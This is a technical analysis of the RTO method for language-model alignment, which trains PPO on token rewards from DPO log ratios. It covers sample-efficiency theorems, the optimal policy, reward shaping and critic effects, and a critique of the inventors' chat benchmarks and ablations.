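The matrix $\Sigma$ summarizes how much the features differ between the two responses in the preference pairs. For pair $i$, let $\psi_i$ be the difference between the two responses' summed features. Then $\Sigma = \sum_i \psi_i \psi_i^\top + \lambda I$, where $\lambda$ is a positive tuning constant. The norm $\|\phi\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} = \sqrt{\phi^\top \Sigma^{-1} \phi}$ is larger for a token whose features differed in fewer pairs. Multiplying this norm by the coefficient $\varrho$ gives a penalty large enough to cover the likely error in the fitted reward.

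If $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the true reward and $\hat\pi$ is the algorithm's output, the theorem states that with high probability

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi) \le 2\varrho\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim d^*}\big[\|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^*}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot \mid s))\big].$$

The left side is how far $\hat\pi$ falls short of $\pi^*$ in reward minus KL penalty. On the right, the expectation under $d^*$ sums over all the tokens of a response written by $\pi^*$, so the term with $\varrho$ is the total uncertainty about the tokens that the best policy would write. It doesn't matter if the data contain little information about bad responses, since the pessimism penalty already makes the policy less likely to write them. The KL term, which comes from the KL penalty in the objective, can only lower the bound and is zero if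 $\hat\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

With good coverage, the uncertainty shrinks as one over the square root of the number of pairs. For example, suppose there is a single feature, and it differs by 1 between the responses in each pair. After $n$ pairs, $\Sigma$ is about $n$, so the uncertainty for a token whose feature equals 1 is about $1/\sqrt{n}$. That is about 0.1 after 100 pairs and 0.01 after 10,000.

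With poor coverage, more data may not help. Suppose two features always differ by the same amount between the responses of a pair. The comparisons then reveal only the sum of the features' weights, so the uncertainty for a token with just one of the features never shrinks to zero, however many pairs the learner sees. Zhong and colleagues also analyze a variant that applies pessimism to the policy's summed features instead of to each token. If the best response contains both features equally, this variant's bound does shrink in the example, and the learner can find a good policy without knowing each token's reward.

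Theorem 4.2 builds on an analysis by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They also show why pessimism matters by constructing cases in which a policy that trusts the maximum-likelihood reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however large the dataset. Under the same coverage condition, the pessimistic policy's loss falls at the square-root rate.

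### The constant in the bound

Zhong and colleagues state $\varrho$ as $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{d})$, a notation that hides constants and logarithms. Lemma A.1 gives the full expression:

$$\varrho = C \sqrt{\frac{d \log(1/\delta)}{\Upsilon} + \lambda B^2}, \qquad \Upsilon = \frac{1}{2 + e^{-2HLB} + e^{2HLB}}.$$

$C$ is a universal constant and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The denominator of $\Upsilon$ is a perfect square, so $1/\sqrt{\Upsilon} = e^{HLB} + e^{-HLB}$. The bound therefore grows exponentially with response length.

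If responses have 1,000 tokens and no token's reward exceeds 0.01 in absolute value, then $LB = 0.01$, $HLB = 10$, and the factor is about 22,000. The error falls only with the square root of the number of preference pairs, so offsetting this factor takes about 485 million times as many pairs. For 2,000-token responses, the factor itself is about 485 million.

The exponential comes from the shape of the Bradley-Terry curve. If each token can contribute up to 0.01 in either direction, two 1,000-token responses can differ by as much as 20 points. At that gap, the worse response wins about one comparison in 485 million, and at a gap of 18 points it wins about one in 66 million. A dataset of ordinary size would almost certainly contain no such upset in either case, so it couldn't be used to tell the two gaps apart. $\Upsilon$ is the slope of the curve at the largest possible gap, where preferences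 give the least information about the scores. Because the guarantee covers the worst case, data with mostly close comparisons would be more informative than it suggests.

The dependence on length disappears if we assume that the total reward is bounded. If the scores of two responses to the same prompt never differ by more than $R$, the same calculation gives a factor of $e^{R/2} + e^{-R/2}$, which is about 3 for $R=2$ and 148 for $R=10$. The assumption is reasonable for chat, since a long answer isn't normally hundreds of times better or worse than a short one. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) and *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) both make an assumption of this kind.

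A bounded total still leaves an exponential dependence on the range of scores, which Jia and colleagues attribute to the Bradley-Terry model itself. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learner can avoid this dependence if it can choose which responses to compare. The paper's algorithm compares new responses with those of a recently improved policy, which keeps the score gaps small enough for the preferences to be informative. This requires new labels during training, whereas RTO uses a fixed set of preference pairs.

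### From the theorem to the practical algorithm

Theoretical and practical RTO both learn token rewards from preferences and then optimize a policy, but they carry out each step differently:

| | Theoretical RTO | Practical RTO |
|---|---|---|
| Token reward | Weighted sum of known features | Log ratio of two neural language models |
| Learning from pairs | Maximum-likelihood fit of the weights | DPO |
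| Uncertainty | Pessimistic correction | No correction |
| Policy optimization | Exact maximization | PPO on sampled responses |
| Sequence-level score | None | Added in the chat experiments |

Zhong and colleagues expect the linear analysis to extend to more general reward functions. The guarantee from Zhan and colleagues supports this because it covers general classes of reward function, although it also relies on pessimism.

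Zhong and colleagues note that optimizing the policy approximately adds one more error term, the difference in value between the exact policy and the approximate one under the learned reward. They cite existing analyses that bound such errors for PPO but do not derive a bound for RTO. This error matters in practice because finding the exact policy would require planning over the whole tree of possible responses.

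The missing pessimism is harder to replace, because practical RTO gives a token the same log-ratio reward whether the preference data contain thousands of similar examples or none. Zhu and colleagues suggest that regularization during policy training can provide some pessimism, and RTO's KL penalty may do so. But unlike the theorem's correction, that penalty depends on distance from the reference model rather than on which features the preference pairs have tested.

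Zhong and colleagues present an experiment as support for both the proposition and the theorem. In it, RTO matches PPO with about one-eighth of the data. Neither result predicts that ratio, because the proposition concerns an exhaustive search and the theorem does not cover how much data PPO needs.

### How much token rewards can help

Read favorably, the two results make RTO's approach plausible. The proposition shows how a learner could reject many responses after seeing only one, if each token's reward reflects what can follow it. The theorem shows that preferences between whole responses can be enough to learn a good policy if the data cover the kind of responses that policy would produce.

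The theorem doesn't show that token rewards reduce the amount of data needed. Zhu and colleagues obtain the same square-root rate when they treat the whole response as a single action. Zhan and colleagues allow rewards that can't be split into token rewards and still need only a polynomial number of samples, given good coverage. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) also treats the response as a single action, but lets the learner collect new comparisons. The learner's total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows only with powers of $\log T$, although the bound has an exponential factor in another parameter. These guarantees depend on the complexity of the reward functions considered, so they avoid the $A^H$ samples needed to test every response separately.

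Jia and colleagues compare feedback at each step with feedback on the whole trajectory. They find that, with a fixed dataset and good coverage, whole-trajectory feedback is no harder to learn from, apart from factors polynomial in $H$. They measure coverage by how much more often a policy reaches a given state and action than the policy that collected the data. In text generation, the final state contains the entire response, so this becomes a ratio of whole-response probabilities. If a policy makes each token of a 1,000-token response 10% more likely than the data-collecting policy does, the ratio is $1.1^{1000}$, or about $2.5 \times 10^{41}$. Good coverage is therefore hard to achieve for long responses, with either kind of feedback.

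Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate how many more trajectories are needed when each has only one label. For trajectories of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, compared with a known minimum of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ when every reward is observed. The extra factor of $H$ is unavoidable even with deterministic transitions and good coverage. For a 1,000-step task, it would mean a thousand times as many trajectories, a substantial increase but far smaller than the exponential gap in Proposition 3.2.

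Exponential gaps do occur in some problems. Ren and Xie prove one for tasks that succeed only if every step succeeds, where a learner that sees only the outcome may need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, find another in a two-step problem, where the number of trials needed grows with the square of the number of features if the learner gets feedback at each step, but exponentially if it sees only the final outcome. They also show that the two kinds of feedback are nearly equivalent if a single distribution of states and actions covers everything the candidate policies might do. The setting of Proposition 3.2 doesn't meet this condition in any useful sense, because its unrestricted policies can reach all $A^H$ responses and no distribution covers them all well.

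All these comparisons give one learner genuine rewards at every step. RTO starts with the same whole-response preferences as standard RLHF, so its token rewards contain no additional human judgments. They can still make learning easier by putting the same information in a more useful form. Jia and colleagues prove that a policy's advantages, which measure how much better each action is than that policy's average action, are valid per-step rewards, because optimizing them leads to the same best policy as optimizing the original reward. Small errors in the advantages cause limited harm if coverage is good. The log ratios of an optimal policy are closely related to these advantages, but RTO has only the DPO model's approximation of those log ratios.

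Jia and colleagues also prove a guarantee for DPO itself. If the set of candidate policies includes the optimal one and their log ratios are bounded, DPO's error falls with the square root of the number of pairs. The error bound again depends on coverage and grows exponentially with the reward range. The guarantee applies to the DPO model as the final policy, so it doesn't cover the next step in RTO, where PPO trains a second model on the first one's log ratios.

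## What the combined reward asks the policy to do

A DPO model can already answer prompts, so training a second policy on its log ratios needs a justification. The policy that maximizes RTO's reward may be better than the DPO model, or the token rewards may help PPO learn faster whatever the optimum is. These explanations lead to different predictions, and the reward formula allows exact calculations about both.

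### The optimum without a sequence-level score

The summarization variant is the simpler case, because it has no sequence-level score. The token log ratios add up to the log ratio of the whole response, so PPO maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \beta_2 \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

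This is the usual KL-penalized objective, with $\beta_1$ times the log ratio as the score and $\beta_2$ as the penalty weight. Its solution has the same form as in the derivation of DPO:

$$\hat\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta_1/\beta_2}.$$

If the two weights are equal, the formula gives back the DPO model, so PPO at its optimum would only reproduce a model the developers already had. In this case the reference probabilities cancel for each token, and the token's reward becomes $-\beta_2 \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{dpo}})$, which penalizes departures from the DPO model. AlignDistil, a later method, builds on a related equivalence to replace PPO with distillation.

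A larger ratio exaggerates the changes that DPO made. Take a prompt with only two possible responses. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the DPO model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The odds in favor of the first response are then 1.5 to the power $\beta_1/\beta_2$:

| $\beta_1/\beta_2$ | Odds for the first response | Its probability | Weights with this ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.60 | Equal weights |
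| 2 | 2.25 | 0.69 | Summarization |
| 5 | 7.59 | 0.88 | Chat |

Long responses have larger log ratios, which makes the exaggeration larger too. A response with a log ratio of 10 is about 22,000 times as probable under the DPO model as under the reference model. At a ratio of 5, that factor is raised to the fifth power, which gives $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$, before normalization.

Raising the ratio to a power above 1 is equivalent to weakening the KL penalty. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* that if a model is optimal for some reward at penalty weight $\beta$, then raising its probability ratio to the power $k$ gives the optimal model for the same reward at weight $\beta/k$. Zhong and colleagues train their DPO models with $\beta = 0.1$. The optimal policy under the summarization weights is therefore the one that is optimal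 for DPO's implicit reward at a penalty weight of 0.05, or 0.02 under the chat weights if the score is left aside.

A weaker penalty can improve a model by itself. Liu and colleagues trained a summarization model with reinforcement learning at $\beta = 0.1$, then approximated other penalty weights during text generation, without retraining. A language-model judge preferred the summaries at some of the weaker penalties, and separately trained models showed the same improvement. They also applied this method to Zephyr-7B, a chat model that its developers had trained with DPO on UltraFeedback at $\beta = 0.1$, the same data source and setting as RTO's chat DPO model. But at an exponent of 10, words in the answers ran together and the text lost coherence.

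RTO might therefore beat its DPO model partly because DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ stayed too close to the reference model. Developers could test this without PPO by training DPO with a smaller $\beta$ or by using the sampling method of Liu and colleagues. Neither test would reproduce the theoretical optimum exactly, because DPO training on finite data can produce different log ratios at a different $\beta$, and the sampling method is an approximation.

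The ratios of 2 and 5 are also only nominal. Dividing only the DPO token rewards by a standard deviation of 0.5 would change a ratio of 5 to 10, while dividing the entire reward, including the KL penalty, would leave it at 5. The summarization configuration also lists 0.05 as the *initial* KL coefficient. Some PPO implementations adjust this coefficient during training, in which case the ratio of 2 would describe only the start of training.

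### Whole responses, not single tokens

The exponent in the formula applies to the probability of a complete response. Applying it separately to each next-token distribution gives a different policy and can reverse a preference.

For example, let every response have two tokens. The first is a or b, the second is c or d, and the reference model gives each of the four responses a probability of 0.25. The DPO model gives ac and ad 0.30 each, bc 0.36 and bd 0.04. It therefore starts with a 60% of the time, but the single most probable response starts with b. The two ways of applying the exponent give these probabilities for starting with a:

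| $\beta_1/\beta_2$ | Exponent on each token | Exponent on whole responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 69% | 58% |
| 5 | 88% | 45% |

The token-by-token policy depends only on the first choice, where the DPO model favors a. The whole-response policy also depends on what can follow, and a large exponent gives most of the probability to the best response, which starts with b.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves a result of this kind for raising a language model's probabilities to a power, which is the same calculation when the reference model gives every response the same probability. The whole-response version favors tokens with a few very likely continuations, while the token-by-token version favors tokens with many continuations that are each less likely. *Power-SMC* (2026) shows that they differ because the token-by-token version rescales the probabilities to sum to one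 at every token, while the whole-response version does so only once, over complete sequences.

PPO moves the policy toward the whole-response optimum only to the extent that its advantages include later rewards. With $\lambda = 0$ and a critic that always predicts zero, each token's advantage would be its own reward, and training would lead to the token-by-token policy. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and a partly trained critic, PPO's updates may move the policy toward something between the two.

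### The optimum with a sequence-level score

The chat variant adds the reward model's score, so the best policy becomes

$$\hat\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta_1/\beta_2} \exp\!\left(\frac{\beta_3\, r(x,y)}{\beta_2}\right).$$

With the published weights, the last factor is $e^{100\,r(x,y)}$ if we ignore normalization. The DPO factor has an exponent of 5, so raising the score by one point has the same effect as raising the log ratio by 20.

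If both models had learned the same Bradley-Terry scores perfectly, adding the DPO token rewards would change the optimum only as much as a smaller KL penalty in standard PPO would. In that case, 0.1 times the log ratio of a response would equal its score $r$ minus a constant for the prompt. With $\beta_1 = 0.05$, the DPO token rewards would sum to half of that, and the total reward would be $1.5r$ minus a constant. Standard PPO would have the same optimum with a KL weight of about 0.0067 instead of 0.01.

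In practice, the two models disagree, and using both may cancel some of their errors. Zhong and colleagues cite earlier work in which an ensemble of reward models reduced overoptimization, the tendency of a policy to exploit a reward model's mistakes.

### Why a short run stays far from the optimum

At a KL weight of 0.01, small differences in score become large differences in probability under the optimal policy. If two responses are equally likely under both the reference model and the DPO model, a lead of 0.1 points makes one of them $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other. The KL penalty does little to stop the policy from always writing the same response. A 100-token response with an average probability of 0.4 per token has a probability of about $10^{-40}$ under the reference model. A policy that always wrote this response would incur a KL penalty of $0.01 \times \ln(10^{40})$,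 or about 0.92. Ignoring the DPO term, that policy would beat the reference model on the objective whenever the response scored more than 0.92 points above the reference model's average.

PPO cannot reach such a policy directly, because a response with probability $10^{-40}$ will practically never appear in a rollout. It can only approach that policy gradually, by reinforcing similar but more probable responses.

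Progress also slows long before the optimum. Return to the two responses with scores 0.1 apart. Let $p$ be the policy's probability for the better one and $z$ the logarithm of its odds. The slope of the objective with respect to $z$ is

$$p(1-p)\,(0.1 - 0.01z).$$

The slope is 0.025 at the start, when $p = 0.5$ and $z = 0$. When $p$ reaches 0.99, the slope is about 0.0005, one forty-seventh of what it was, although the optimal $p$ is 0.99995. In a language model, the same weights also determine the outputs for many other prompts, which can slow progress further.

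Zhong and colleagues report that training for more than one pass through the prompts brought little improvement, but the policy may not have reached the optimum, since the slope becomes small well before that point. The formulas therefore describe the direction of training better than its result. In a short run, the result depends heavily on how quickly and accurately PPO assigns credit to individual tokens.

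### Token rewards as reward shaping

Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to speed up learning, but it can change what the policy learns to do. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that receives a bonus for touching the ball. The agent might learn to touch the ball repeatedly instead of trying to win.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found that potential shaping avoids this problem. With $\Phi(s)$ as the potential of state $s$, the shaped reward is

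$$\tilde r_h = r_h + \Phi(s_{h+1}) - \Phi(s_h).$$

Without discounting, the changes in potential add up to zero when the agent returns to the state it started from, so repeatedly touching the ball gains nothing. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* shows that adding changes in potential to the reward preserves the optimal policy, and that any other added reward may change it unless one makes further assumptions about the task.

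The DPO token rewards have the required form. Let the potential be the scaled log ratio of the response so far:

$$\Phi(s_h) = \beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_{<h} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{<h} \mid x)}.$$

The potential is zero at the prompt and changes with each token by exactly that token's DPO reward.

But RTO as published does not meet one condition of the theorem. In a task that ends, every final state must have the same potential, normally zero. Under RTO, the final potential is the sum of all the DPO token rewards, which differs between responses and so affects which response is best. Subtracting this sum at the last token fixes this, because each response then has the same total reward as it would without the DPO model, and only the timing of the reward changes. Zhong and colleagues call this variant RS-PPO and test it against RTO.

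In the earlier three-token example, the correction raises the last token's reward from 1.0203 to 1.0256. The three rewards (+0.0091, −0.0347 and +1.0256) then add up to 1.0, as in standard PPO.

### Why an exact critic would remove the benefit

Suppose the critic predicts future reward perfectly. Without shaping, its prediction at state $s_h$ is $V(s_h)$. With shaping, part of the reward has already arrived by then, so the correct prediction is $V(s_h) - \Phi(s_h)$. The surprise at token $h$ becomes

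$$\big[r_h + \Phi(s_{h+1}) - \Phi(s_h)\big] + \big[V(s_{h+1}) - \Phi(s_{h+1})\big] - \big[V(s_h) - \Phi(s_h)\big] = r_h + V(s_{h+1}) - V(s_h).$$

The potentials cancel, leaving the original surprise $\delta_h$. GAE sums these surprises with fixed weights, so the potentials don't change the advantages, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

For example, suppose the correct prediction is 0.7 before the second token of the example and 0.5 after it. Without shaping, the surprise is $0.5 - 0.7 = -0.2$. With shaping, the reward is −0.0347 and the predictions become 0.6909 before the token and 0.5256 after it, so the surprise is still $-0.0347 + 0.5256 - 0.6909 = -0.2$.

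The argument extends to an imperfect critic. Let $C(s)$ be the prediction of a critic trained on the shaped rewards. PPO would compute the same advantages, and the same errors for training the critic, if it used the original rewards and took $C(s) + \Phi(s)$ as the critic's prediction. Using the corrected token rewards is therefore equivalent to adding the DPO model's running log ratio to the critic's output. This can help early in training, when $C$ is inaccurate, but it eventually becomes unnecessary if the critic can learn the correct predictions without it.

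Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) proves the corresponding result for Q-learning, an algorithm that stores an estimate of future reward for each action in each state. The proof compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with each state's potential added to its estimates. Given the same experience, both learners change their estimates by the same amounts and choose their next actions with the same probabilities.

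Wiewiora concludes that when a learner stores each state separately in a table, one may as well put the potential into the initial estimates, but that shaping might still help a learner with a restricted representation of the state. This exception could apply to RTO. In the chat experiments, the critic has about one billion parameters and the DPO model has eight billion, so the DPO model may detect differences in quality that the critic cannot represent, however long it trains.

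### What $\lambda = 0.95$ adds

Schulman and colleagues point out that GAE is itself a form of shaping. It uses the critic's prediction as the potential and gives later shaped rewards less weight. If the critic is good, those later rewards add little information about the current token. But if the critic predicts zero everywhere, the shaped rewards are the same as the original ones, so GAE undercounts the current token's effect on later rewards.

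With $\lambda = 0.95$, a reward that arrives 100 tokens later has a direct weight of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. In the earlier 200-token example, the final score has a weight of about 0.03% in the arithmetic slip's advantage, so a score of −1 would lower that advantage by only 0.0003. If the DPO model gives the faulty token a log ratio of −2, the token's DPO reward is −0.1, which enters the advantage at full weight.

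If $\lambda$ were 1, the corrected token rewards would change only the variance of the updates. The rewards from token $h$ onward would add up to the original total minus the potential $\Phi(s_h)$, which depends only on the text before the token, so subtracting it wouldn't change the average update. At $\lambda = 0.95$, if the critic is imperfect, the DPO rewards also change the average update. Whether this helps or harms depends on whether the DPO model is right about the token.

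Standard PPO also uses $\lambda$ to construct the critic's training targets, so a low value can keep the critic from learning about distant rewards. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) measured this effect by training a 32-billion-parameter model to write long solutions to competition math problems, with one reward per solution, +1 if the answer was correct and −1 if not. With $\lambda = 0.95$ throughout and a critic initialized from a reward model, the responses became shorter and the model solved only 5.6% of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

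Part of the problem was that the critic started as a reward model, which learns to score complete responses and so tends to give low scores to unfinished ones. Its predicted value rises as a response nears completion, and PPO wrongly credits individual tokens for this rise. The errors accumulate most at early tokens, which pushes the policy toward short answers. Yuan and colleagues first trained the critic on responses from a fixed policy, which raised the result to 29.4%. They then set $\lambda$ to 1 for the critic's targets while keeping it below 1 for the policy, which raised the result to 41.9%.

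These changes did not alter the rewards, so a large part of PPO's weakness on this task came from its critic. The size of the effect may not carry over to RTO, because chat responses of up to 1,024 tokens are shorter and the training on this task included no KL penalty. But RTO's critic also starts from a reward model, and its PPO uses the same $\lambda$ of 0.95, so it could have a similar problem.

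Shaping does not always help a weak critic. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) shows that it can make policy-gradient updates noisier if the potential is too far above the average reward. For example, in a one-step task where the reward is always about 0.2, a potential of 0.6 changes the number that multiplies each update from 0.2 to −0.4, which quadruples the variance. The paper suggests that this might happen if the potential is the value of an optimal policy but the current policy is still poor.

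The DPO potential resembles this case. If the DPO model were optimal and the true reward arrived only at the end, the potential would equal $\beta_1/\beta$ times the change in $V^*$ since the prompt. This ratio is 0.5 in the chat experiments. A promising but difficult opening could therefore earn a reward even if the current policy usually fails to complete it well.

### Predictions

If RTO's gains come mainly from easier credit assignment, the timing of the DPO token rewards should matter more than their total. Most of the gain should then remain if each token keeps its reward and the sum of those rewards is subtracted at the last token. Giving the whole sum at the last token instead should lose most of the gain.

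The gains should also shrink as the critic improves. Training the critic before the policy, giving it more capacity, or using $\lambda = 1$ for its targets should help standard PPO more than RTO. RTO's gain over standard PPO should be largest for long responses and early in training, when the critic's value estimates for early tokens are least reliable.

If RTO instead benefits mainly from a better optimum, a DPO model trained with a smaller $\beta$ should come close to the summarization variant, and standard PPO with a smaller KL penalty should come close to the chat variant. A better critic should help both methods about equally, and subtracting the DPO sum should remove much of the gain.

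These tests can distinguish the two explanations only for the chat variant, where a sequence-level score remains after the subtraction. In the summarization variant, the DPO sum is the only source of preference information, so subtracting it would leave just the KL penalty, and the best policy would be the reference model.

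## The inventors' experiments

Zhong and colleagues test RTO mainly on chat, with a smaller experiment on summarization. They use two of the chat runs to check predictions from the shaping analysis. One run subtracts the sum of the DPO rewards at the last token, and the other gives the whole sum there. The results suggest that the timing of these rewards matters much more than their total. But they report only one score per method, and their main PPO baseline differs from RTO in reward model, critic and learning rate.

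### Seven chat models

The comparison includes seven models: a public version of Llama-3-8B that its developers had already fine-tuned on varied example answers, called the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, and six models derived from it. RTO-RL, the Hugging Face account that hosts the paper's released models, lists the DPO model's preference data as a binarized version of UltraFeedback, with one preferred and one rejected response per prompt. Zhong and colleagues describe the annotations as human feedback, but GPT-4 produced the ratings. Each method used one pass through its training data.

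Besides DPO and PPO, the baselines include three variants of DPO. R-DPO adds a penalty for length. SimPO drops the reference model and scores a response by its average log probability per token. TDPO limits divergence from the reference model at the token level.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | Arena-Hard, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 13.22 | 8.58 | 9.2 | 8.9 |
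| DPO | 17.40 | 12.23 | 13.2 | 13.8 |
| R-DPO | 18.34 | 12.03 | 14.2 | 14.1 |
| TDPO | 20.13 | 11.97 | 13.2 | 12.3 |
| PPO | 19.47 | 12.89 | 16.2 | 15.6 |
| SimPO | 25.46 | 20.20 | 14.5 | 15.2 |
| RTO | 27.00 | 22.45 | 20.3 | 21.4 |

RTO has the highest score in every column. Adjusting for length reduces its lead over PPO on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.6 to 7.5 points, so longer answers may explain about two points of the raw lead. On Arena-Hard, adjusting for style reduces the lead from 5.8 to 4.1 points.

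Some of these differences are too large to explain by the choice of test prompts. If we treat each length-controlled score as a simple percentage of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, the standard error is about 1.6 points for RTO and 1.4 for PPO. The standard error of their difference is about 2.1 points, and the difference itself is 3.6 times as large. But SimPO is 1.5 points behind RTO, which is less than one standard error.

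*LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports 95% confidence intervals on Arena-Hard for other preference-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B. The intervals are about ±1.5 points for a score of 16.3 and about ±2 points for a score of 20.1. If RTO and PPO have similar intervals, the difference between their scores is uncertain by about 2.5 points, so RTO's lead over PPO of 4.1 points is larger than chance in the prompts would explain. RTO's lead of 5.8 points over SimPO is even clearer.

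These calculations don't account for variation between training runs. Repeating the same training with a different random seed produces a different model, and reinforcement learning adds randomness because the policy generates its own training responses. Zhong and colleagues report no repeated runs, so readers can't tell how much a second PPO or RTO run would have differed from the first.

### Changing when the token rewards arrive

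The ablations, which change one part of a method at a time, provide better evidence about the cause of the gain. In the first, Zhong and colleagues add the DPO token rewards within each sentence and give the total at the end of the sentence. In the second, they give the total for the whole response at its last token. Neither change affects the total reward for any response, so the best possible policy stays the same.

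In contrast, RS-PPO keeps the timing of the DPO rewards but removes them from the total by subtracting their sum at the last token.

The earlier three-token example shows how the runs differ. Suppose that its second token ends a sentence. Leaving out the KL terms, the rewards are:

| Run | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Total | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTO | +0.0091 | −0.0347 | +1.0203 | 0.9947 | 27.00 |
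| DPO rewards once per sentence | 0 | −0.0256 | +1.0203 | 0.9947 | 23.77 |
| All DPO rewards at the end | 0 | 0 | +0.9947 | 0.9947 | 21.09 |
| RS-PPO | +0.0091 | −0.0347 | +1.0256 | 1.0000 | 27.52 |
| PPO with RTO's reward model and critic | 0 | 0 | +1.0000 | 1.0000 | Not reported |

The score falls as the rewards arrive later. Moving all of them to the end lowers the score by 5.9 points, or 2.8 standard errors by the same rough calculation as before. The per-sentence run scores between the other two, but differs from each by only about 1.4 standard errors. GAE would lead us to expect an intermediate score. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the first token of a 20-token sentence directly receives only about 38% of the sentence's reward, but it would receive far less from a reward hundreds of tokens later.

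RS-PPO is the most informative run because it separates the two proposed explanations. It cancels the DPO total, and because potential shaping preserves the optimal policy, it has the same optimum as PPO with the small reward model alone. If RTO's advantage came from a better optimum, RS-PPO should have lost much of that advantage. It scored half a point higher than RTO, a difference well within the sampling error, so a change in the objective doesn't seem necessary to achieve RTO's score.

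This also limits what the paper's theory can explain. Theorem 4.2 is about the policy that maximizes the learned token rewards, but RS-PPO does as well as RTO even though its optimal policy doesn't depend on the DPO rewards. The result fits the general argument for dense rewards better than the theorem.

If the corrected token rewards made a large difference to RS-PPO, its critic must have been far from exact for much of the run, because an exact critic would cancel their effect.

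A short run can follow a different path even when the optimum is preserved. If the tokens of a 300-token response have an average DPO reward of +0.005, their rewards sum to 1.5, and RS-PPO subtracts 1.5 at the last token. With a critic that predicts zero, a token 100 places before the end receives about +0.1 from its own and later DPO rewards, but only −0.009 from the correction. Until the critic learns to predict that correction, RS-PPO encourages the DPO model's favored tokens almost as strongly as RTO does.

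The token rewards might therefore help by showing PPO which tokens lead to a high score from the reward model, as the shaping analysis suggests. Or the policy might learn the DPO model's preferences before the critic can offset them. Both explanations depend on timing, and the benchmark scores can't distinguish between them. Tracking the reward model's score and the DPO log ratio separately during an RS-PPO run would help. If the second explanation is right, the log ratio should rise early and fall back as the critic improves.

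All four runs use $\lambda = 0.95$ and train a one-billion-parameter critic in the same way, so the 5.9-point gap shows the benefit of early rewards only for this setup. A better critic, or a higher $\lambda$ for its training targets, might close part of the gap without any token rewards.

### The claim about one-eighth of the data

Zhong and colleagues also trained RTO and PPO on different amounts of data. They report that RTO reached PPO's performance with one-eighth of the data and kept improving as they added more, while PPO stopped improving early.

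The meaning of this claim depends on whether Zhong and colleagues removed prompts, preference pairs or both. They refer to "a fraction of the full dataset" but don't specify whether they retrained the DPO model and reward model for the smaller runs.

The binarized UltraFeedback dataset has about 61,000 training prompts, so an eighth is about 7,600. At 128 prompts per batch, PPO training would take about 60 batches instead of 480. If only the number of PPO prompts was reduced, the DPO model had still learned from all 61,000 preference pairs before the short run began. In that case, the experiment would show that RTO needs fewer rollouts once the DPO model is trained, which saves computation but no preference labels.

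If the inventors also reduced the number of preference pairs, the result would be more impressive, because the DPO model would have learned useful token rewards from about 7,600 comparisons. Only that experiment would support a claim that RTO needs less feedback. The sample-efficiency theorem is about the number of preference pairs, so an experiment that varies only the prompts cannot test it.

The factor of eight may also exaggerate the difference in learning speed. It compares RTO on an eighth of the data with PPO on all of it, but PPO's score levelled off before the end. If PPO came close to its final score after half the data, RTO would need a quarter as much data as PPO to perform equally well, not an eighth. The ratio also depends on how well PPO was tuned, since a better-tuned run would give RTO a higher score to match.

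### Differences between the PPO and RTO runs

The two methods share a batch size, a clipping range, a KL weight and a value of $\lambda$. They differ in these respects:

| Setting | PPO | RTO |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence-level reward model | 8 billion parameters | 1 billion parameters |
| Starting point of the reward model | The SFT model | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Critic | 8 billion parameters, from the reward model | 1 billion parameters, from the reward model |
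| Token rewards | None | From an 8-billion-parameter DPO model |
| Policy learning rate | 0.0000008 | 0.0000005 |
| Critic learning rate | 0.000009 | 0.000009 |

RTO's smaller reward model and critic would normally put it at a disadvantage, since larger models tend to be more accurate. But Meta had already trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to follow instructions and satisfy human preferences, so RTO's reward model and critic may benefit from data that the PPO baseline never used. The two critics also use the same learning rate despite an eightfold difference in size, and the best rate for one may not suit the other.

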